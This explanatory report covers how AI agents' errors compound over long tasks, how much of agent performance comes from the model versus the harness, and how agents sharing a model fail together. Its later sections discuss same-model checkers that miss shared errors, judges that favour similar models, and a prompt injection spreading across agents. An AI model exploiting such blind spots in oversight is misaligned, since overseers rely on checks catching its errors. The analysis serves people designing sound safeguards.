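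Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues describe progress on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including one for online shopping. Their main score counts any mistake as a failure, even if the model later corrects it, so the study is better evidence about how errors spread than about how often agents recover.

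### Task length in human hours

Steps in real work are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and runs an agent six times on each. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person.

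*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which supports the view that agents can recover from errors.

By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the exact number literally. METR has too few long tasks to be more precise. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

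The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a recent doubling time of about 4.3 months. If the compounding formula held, agents' effective error rate would be halving about every 4.3 months.

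However, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to work out how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A formula in which every extra minute adds the same risk of failure can't produce that pattern.

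In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving on tasks where software can check the result but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An agent can fix code after a failed test because it sees the failure, but it gets no such signal when a research idea is poor.

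### Ord's half-life and the later test

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to METR's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. For a task that takes a person time t:

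P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent completes half of 12-hour tasks and its chance of failing each hour is constant, it would complete 25% of 24-hour tasks. Ord found that this simple model fitted the data well, and explained it by treating a task as a series of steps, where failing any one ends the attempt.

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change with length:

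P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped his assumption of a constant rate.

The difference is large away from the horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves give:

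| Task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a person 1.2 hours | 93% success | 84% success |
| Takes a person 12 hours | 50% success | 50% success |
| Takes a person 48 hours | 6% success | 20% success |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Agents do better on long tasks than the constant rate implies, but worse on short ones. The last row matters most to a builder who wants an agent to work unattended, but it is also the least certain. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does, which here would be about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

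The failure rate may fall because agents repair their mistakes, but differences between tasks could produce the same curve. METR's curve can't separate these explanations because it uses only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, not when a run went wrong or whether the agent recovered. If an agent can do some tasks easily and others hardly at all, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, and the failure rate falls once mainly easy ones are left.

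METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many failures on long tasks that look like bad luck therefore happen because the agent can't do that particular task, so running it again won't help.

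### A million moves without an error

MAKER, a system from the IT company Cognizant, is designed on the assumption that the compounding formula holds, and it uses voting to try to keep errors from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, a single agent would have essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake.

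MAKER makes a separate call to a model for each move:

1. The harness gives the model the strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model sees none of the earlier history, so old mistakes and clutter can't affect it.
2. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position.
3. The harness discards any output that is too long or in the wrong format. It doesn't try to repair the format, because a malformed answer often comes from confused reasoning.
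4. The harness keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

If the model is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to one alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is:

P(right move) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of three would raise that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

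Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the system solved the puzzle without error. This disproves the claim that a model's error rate must cause it to fail at any sufficiently long task. The result depended on how many steps each vote covered. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on whole answers barely increased the number of steps a model could manage. Long answers seldom match exactly, so the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each vote.

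Even here, the errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. When the harness repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding malformed answers was enough for this puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

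### Why the refund agent is different

Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi, which a short program can solve, to test execution, and they supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Each position had one right move, the model had everything it needed to find it, and the harness could compare answers character by character.

Voting can correct some of the errors in a refund. In the earlier example, a model gave the correct amount 98% of the time. A majority vote over three independent attempts would raise this to about 99.9%. The harness can hold the vote before it contacts the payment system, so errors that the vote catches would be corrected before any money is sent.

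Other parts of the task aren't suited to voting. MAKER's voting method works only when the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With the customer who bought two pairs of headphones, the model may choose the wrong pair in most of its attempts, and more votes would then make that mistake more certain. The same applies to a photograph that the model consistently misjudges.

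The steps aren't known in advance either, because they depend on what the customer says. The agent can have the model write five versions of its next message, but it can send only one, and five good versions will rarely match word for word. Another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it can be wrong too. Each call also can't rely on a short, complete description of the current situation, because a remark from ten messages ago may decide whether the customer qualifies.

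Longer office work has the same difficulties, and early evidence suggests that agents do much worse on it than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and part from how the human times were estimated. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it would finish sooner. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. These figures don't show whether the extra failures come from accumulated small errors or from single steps that the agents could never do.

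### A test on real work

To test whether small errors add up, researchers would have to make a task longer without making it harder. For the refund agent, they could compare orders with one, five and 20 returned items, where each item needs the same kind of decision. If the agent handles 99% of single items correctly, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, it should get every item right in about 82% of the 20-item orders (0.99²⁰). With 200 such orders, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

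A result well below 82% would mean that mistakes or clutter from earlier items were causing new mistakes. A result well above 82% would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be repairing its errors or the errors might be concentrated in a few difficult conversations.

To separate those explanations, the researchers would plant errors. In a copy of the shop's systems, they would change one of the agent's decisions, such as the amount for the fifth item, and let the run continue. They would record whether the agent noticed, after how many steps, and whether it corrected the amount before the payment went out. They would also compare the later items with those in unaltered runs, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

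Such a test would settle the question for one agent in one shop. For a more general answer, researchers would have to repeat it with several models on other kinds of work, including work where no database holds the right answer. People who know the job would then have to review every step, because an agent that made no mistakes and one that repaired its mistakes can have the same final success rate.

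## How much of an agent's performance comes from the model

Estimates from 2026 studies vary widely. The model accounts for about 3% of the differences between agents' scores in one experiment and 88% in an analysis of a public leaderboard. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers compared different models and harnesses.

These percentages describe differences between agents. They can't describe a single agent's score, because an agent without a model would score nothing at all.

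### Splitting the differences

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents for medical work, write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The model effect is the gap between a model's average score across all the harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the gap between a harness's average score across all the models and the overall average. The interaction is positive when a model and harness score higher together than those two effects predict, and negative when they score lower. The noise is the gap between one run's score and the average score of all runs with the same model and harness.

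Suppose a builder tests two models in two harnesses on refund cases and runs each pairing twice. These invented figures are the share of cases the agent handles correctly, with the two runs in brackets:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 77% (75%, 79%) | 65% (63%, 67%) |
| Model 2 | 71% (69%, 73%) | 67% (65%, 69%) |

The overall average is 70%. Model 1 averages 71% and Model 2 averages 69%, so the model effect is one point up or down. The harnesses average 74% and 66%, a harness effect of four points. From these two effects, Model 1 should score 70 + 1 + 4 = 75% in harness A. It scores 77%, so the interaction is two points. Each run is also two points away from its pairing's average. Squaring the effects and dividing by their total gives the shares:

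| Part | Effect (points) | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Harness | 4 | 16 | 64% |
| Interaction | 2 | 4 | 16% |
| Noise | 2 | 4 | 16% |

Model 1 leads Model 2 by six points in harness A and trails it by two in harness B. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses whenever the interaction between model and harness is larger than the model effect. The model effect is small for models that perform similarly, so even a modest interaction can reverse their ranking. Noise can also reverse it. Two runs of the same agent differ by four points here, so Model 2's two-point lead in harness B may be luck.

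### Where the harness mattered more

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, and they first cite public results. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the six, and it gained another 9.5 points, reaching 55.4%, in a different harness, Claude Code. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness written for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

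Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are loose, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. They therefore ran their own grid of three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pairing. The minimal harness neither summarised old steps nor retried failed tool calls, the improved one did both, and the full one also checked each step. The cells show the percentage of tasks solved:

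| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Splitting these averages as above gives about 3% for the model, 87.5% for the harness and 9.5% for the interaction. Noise has little effect on these results, since no score changed by more than a point between runs.

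The study's design favoured this outcome. Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they were within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and the minimal harness lacks features that most commercial coding agents have. But with only the other two harnesses included, the harness's share is still about 71%.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 private tasks from scientific research and industry, has a similar result with newer models. The model HY4 scored 38.3 in a harness called DSH and 27.3 in one called CodeBuddy. The difference is 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4), or 8.6 points when counting only runs that finished in time. Replacing HY4 with a smaller version in CodeBuddy lowered the score by 5.1 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DSH lowered it by 6.0.

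However, only HY4 ran in two harnesses, so the result is based on a single change of harness. The 11 agents in the benchmark scored from 19.8 to 61.3. Nobody can tell how much of that range is due to the models, because the top two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, ran only in OpenAI's Codex.

*OfficePrism* (2026), which covers business tasks, avoids that problem by running ten models in each of five harnesses. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, and by 15.4 points at most.

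### Where the model mattered more

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public leaderboards with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In words, the equation is:

log-odds of success = model's ability + harness's ability + extra for the pairing − task's difficulty

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of success, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. A harness that adds 1 would raise the success rate from 50% to 73% on a hard task, but only from 88% to 95% on an easier one. The extra for the pairing includes the interaction between model and harness, run-to-run noise and differences that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the harness's version.

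The first data set contains 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from October 2023 to September 2026, each scored on all 500 tasks. The second contains 143 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. These submissions usually include five attempts per task.

| Data | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
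| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The figures in the first row are the least trustworthy. Of the 111 models in the data, 93 appeared in only one harness. If no other model used that harness either, a high score could be due to the model or the harness, and how the method divides the credit depends mostly on its assumptions. Bulut therefore removed every run whose model had only one harness or whose harness had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs were left. The remaining 35 runs cover ten models and ten harnesses, with each model in at least two harnesses and each harness used by at least two models.

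These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The interval is 54% to 93% for the model's share and 2% to 39% for the harness's share, so the model's share is larger even at the low end of its interval. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far more models that were run with several harnesses, and its interval for the model's share is much narrower, at 82% to 93%.

Bulut also tested how well these abilities predict the score of a model and harness that had each appeared before but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. The average of the model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the harness didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

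These are not controlled experiments, because teams choose their model and harness together. They also probably submit harnesses they have already tuned, so bad harnesses are rare on a leaderboard. Public data can also mislead in the other direction. Two SWE-bench files were damaged, and one of them marked every task as unsolved for an agent with a reported score of 69.6%. If Bulut had left them in, the variance for the pairing would have been more than five times as large.

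*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores also varied more with the model than with the harness. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

### Running every model in every harness

Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses three times on each of 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. Because they repeated each combination, they could separate the interaction between model and harness from noise, which Bulut could not do.

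| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Multi-step work on clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Using hospital websites | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The noise is largest for work on clinical data because the agents rarely succeeded. Even the best pairing averaged only about 10%, so one or two lucky runs could change the ranking.

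The harness mattered most for long patient histories. Wang and colleagues traced part of this effect to whether the agent delivered an answer at all, which was the main difference between harnesses on both patient histories and calculations. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only two to six points. In one harness, turning on an optional reminder for agents that had not filed their answer raised a model's score on patient histories from 42% to 51%.

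The five models have 26 to 120 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models might fail less often to deliver an answer, which would reduce the harness's share.

A harness can also do so much of the work that the choice of model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical data. When the models had to do those jobs themselves, four still got every record right and two scored zero.

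The same team tried three models in the four harnesses that come with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%. Differences between tasks and noise accounted for nearly all the rest. This study is the closest of these to a refund agent's work, but it is too small to rely on. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 15 tasks once, and switching harnesses changed the score by at most four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

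### How often the ranking reverses

Zhang and colleagues' grid allows nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses, and the models' ranking reverses in six of them. Three of those six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. Bulut found reversals in only two of 15 such comparisons, both with small gaps.

Some reversals are too large to dismiss as noise. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 22 pairings of model and harness on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude led GPT by 7.9 points in the OpenHands harness but trailed it by 30.2 points in the PI harness. In the logs, the models began almost all repairs themselves, so their scores may have depended heavily on whether the harness reported failures in a form that the particular model could use. Training can also make a model's performance depend on the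 harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

Other rankings stay the same when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness, and in the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order each time, and the harness mainly affected how much results varied between attempts. But in *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than MiniMax at software repair in OpenAI's Codex but worse in OpenCode.

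*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how far a ranking would hold up if researchers repeated the test under other conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. If a test had unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be:

reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of harnesses)

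The formula omits the average effect of a harness because that effect raises or lowers every model's score equally. For a ranking from a single harness, the formula gives about 0.94 on Bulut's 35 crossed runs and about 0.24 on Zhang and colleagues' grid. A leaderboard that uses one harness could therefore rank a broad range of models well and still be nearly useless for ordering three closely matched models.

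Testing models in more harnesses would improve the reliability of their ranking more than adding tasks would. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. For Online Mind2Web, the web benchmark on which Claude and OpenAI models did best in different harnesses, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The same analysis also found that changing the harness often changes which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, so agents with equal scores can solve different tasks.

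Safety scores show a similar pattern. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the harness had almost no effect on average, but its effect on particular benchmarks was about three times as large. A harness can make an agent safer on one test and less safe on another, so an average effect close to zero doesn't show that the harness is harmless.

### Why the shares differ so much

The model's and harness's shares depend most on which models are compared. In the invented example, if Model 2 had scored 20 points lower in both harnesses, the model effect would have been 11 points instead of one. The model's share would have risen from 4% to 83%, and the harness's would have fallen from 64% to 11%, even though the harnesses were the same.

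Wang and colleagues' results show this with real agents. For long patient histories, they divided how much scores varied when only the harness changed by how much they varied when only the model changed. The ratio was 0.64 across all five models, so the model mattered more, but 1.45 across just the three main models, so the harness mattered more. In Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models chosen for their similarity, the ratio was 7.8. Bulut's SWE-bench data span a much wider range, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2% over three years of progress.

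The choice of harnesses also affects the result. A comparison that includes a bare-bones harness will attribute a larger share of performance to the harness than a comparison between polished products. Crossing models with harnesses matters too, as the jump from 53% to 81% in Bulut's SWE-bench results shows.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with studies of this kind if such studies consistently found that harnesses varied less in ability than models. Bulut found this on both leaderboards. But his results don't refute the thesis, because it covers only long tasks and models of similar ability, while the leaderboards include models of very different ability.

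Two large leaderboards and a fully crossed experiment provide good evidence that the model matters most when comparing a wide range of models. The evidence that the harness matters most among closely matched models is weaker. It comes mainly from one grid of three models and a few single swaps, and *Beyond Final Scores* found that the order of three leading models didn't change.

### Choosing among close rivals

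A builder can use published agent scores to shorten a long list of models. If one model is 30 points behind another in a competent harness, a different harness is unlikely to close the gap, although it can happen, as in the reversal that Li, Zhou and colleagues found. Testing the models alone on a few questions is cheap and can also separate strong candidates from weak ones, as the PACE study found.

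Published scores are much less useful for choosing between the last two or three candidates. Bulut's predictions for new pairings were off by four to seven points, which is more than the gap between many leading models. If two finalists are three points apart in someone else's harness, the builder knows little about which will do better in the refund agent. Bulut advises testing a model in the harness that will run it. A model developer's own harness is not a safe substitute, since Li, Zhou and colleagues found that it was not reliably the best one for the developer's model.

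When finalists are this close, improving the harness may also help more than switching models. But the gains of 8.5 to 13 points in Zhang and colleagues' grid came from adding basic features, so a builder whose harness already has retries, summaries and checks should expect smaller gains.

Cost can be a reason to choose between agents with similar scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

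### An experiment with rivals and a broad field

Testing every model with every harness wouldn't settle the dispute by itself, because the result would largely depend on which models were chosen. Researchers would need two groups of models in the same experiment, for example five of similar ability and five that range from weak to strong. They should choose the similar models by their average score across all the harnesses on a separate set of tasks, because a leaderboard that uses one harness could make two models look equal when they aren't.

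The harnesses should be ones that builders actually use, and each should get the same amount of tuning for every model. Otherwise, a harness tuned for Claude would look like a natural fit. Half the tasks should be short and half long, since Zhang and colleagues' argument applies only to long ones. Running each pairing at least five times would help distinguish the interaction between model and harness from noise.

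The researchers would then calculate the shares separately for the five rivals and for all ten models. Zhang and colleagues can be right only if the harness accounts for more than the model among the rivals on long tasks. A large interaction between model and harness among the rivals would mean that developers can't choose either one well without considering the other.

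## Whether agents built on the same model fail together

If a model's weaknesses pass into every agent that runs on it, those agents may all go wrong on the same cases. A builder who adds a second agent as a safeguard could then get much less protection than expected. How much this matters depends on how the agents are connected:

- **Many organisations use one model.** Three shops run refund agents on a model that misreads complaints in Swahili. No shop makes more mistakes than it would alone, but the same customers lose out at all three.
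- **Several agents on one model cooperate.** One agent summarises the complaint and another decides the refund. Both may misunderstand the same phrase.
- **A model judges its own output.** The agent proposes a refund of $120, and another call to the same model approves it. If the model confused the list price with the price paid the first time, it may well do so again.

### How often two systems are wrong together

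Suppose two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and, for equally accurate systems, 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each system errs 10% of the time, p₁p₂ is 1% and the square root is 9%. Independent systems are both wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% of the time. A checker would then miss 55% of the agent's errors, not the 10% a builder would expect by assuming independence.

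Shared errors can also help. If two agents work in sequence, each is wrong 10% of the time, and both have to be right, then 19% of cases fail when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 14.5%, because the agents are more often wrong on the same cases. Shared errors are most dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

### The worry about monoculture

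The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's only crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that is identical for everyone who uses it. Both firms can rationally choose the shared ranking even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither used it. If both use it, the firm that hires second has to take the ranking's second choice, whereas with its own ranking it could often hire its own first choice.

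*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the same person is more likely to get a bad outcome from every decision-maker when the decision-makers' systems share components. Sharing training data made this more likely, but the results for sharing a foundation model were mixed.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%.

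Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which the measure does not account for. Whatever the cause, a second model that gives the same wrong answer as the first is no use as a safeguard against that error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure allows for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance:

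similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would have. The observed agreement uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

Measurements from 2026 show how little independence a group of models can have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 people, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between k judges into a number of independent votes:

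effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was no better than its best member on this data set, and worse on two others.

Correlated votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations also amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one judge alone.

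Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. People's errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, even though surprising events push their forecasts the same way too. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A builder therefore can't judge how independent two models will be from their developers' names alone.

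Multiple-choice tests may also understate the problem, because some model will often guess correctly when given answer options, which agents mostly don't have. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and almost none with them.

### When a model marks its own work

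Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's mistakes. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of stronger models.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

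A second copy of the agent's model may catch an occasional mistake when it judges the agent's work, because its output varies between runs. But it is badly suited to catching a persistent weakness, because it has the same weakness. A check written in ordinary code doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

### Pairs of agents on refund tasks

The closest evidence to the refund agent comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They ran 18,000 tasks, such as applying a refund policy, adding up an order or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always used Mistral Small and handed its work to a second agent, whose model varied:

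| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both would fail if independent | First agent's failures that the second got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 37% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| Ministral 8B (same developer, smaller) | 51% | 38% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different developer) | 37% | 33% | 14% | 13% |

The first agent failed 38% to 39% of the time. When both agents ran Mistral Small, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from a different developer did not reliably weaken it further. A different model did not always help more than a second copy of the first agent's model. Ministral 8B succeeded on fewer of the tasks the first agent failed than a second copy did, because it was much less accurate.

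The handoff probably exaggerates the overlap, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in another arrangement, two copies of Mistral Small that never saw each other's output both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

Using a stronger model made a much larger difference. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent and Mistral Small the second, both failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, or under 2%. Grok failed no other tasks, so Mistral Small had few failures to correct, and it corrected none of them.

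Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that their main comparison changes both the model and its ability, so it can't fully separate their effects. It also uses small models on two kinds of work. Evidence from deployed agents would need to show which comparable cases agents at different companies got wrong, and which models and harnesses they used. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the harness often changes which tasks an agent solves, so two companies using the same model may share fewer failures than these tests suggest.

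Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* of "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. A checker that sees an agent's explanation before deciding might accept the agent's mistake, even if the two run on different models. Measuring this would require testing the same checker with and without the explanation.

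### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the objection about exclusion is weak because, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. They accept that several equally good algorithms can collectively choose better candidates than one, and that a shared algorithm may explore too few unfamiliar options. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

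The point about detection applies well to language models. If the three shops share a model that misreads Swahili, one shop's complaint could lead the developer to fix the problem for all of them. If they used three models with the same problem, each model's developer might have to discover it separately. But a bad update to a shared model can reach every shop at once, and a prompt injection that works on one agent is more likely to work on the others.

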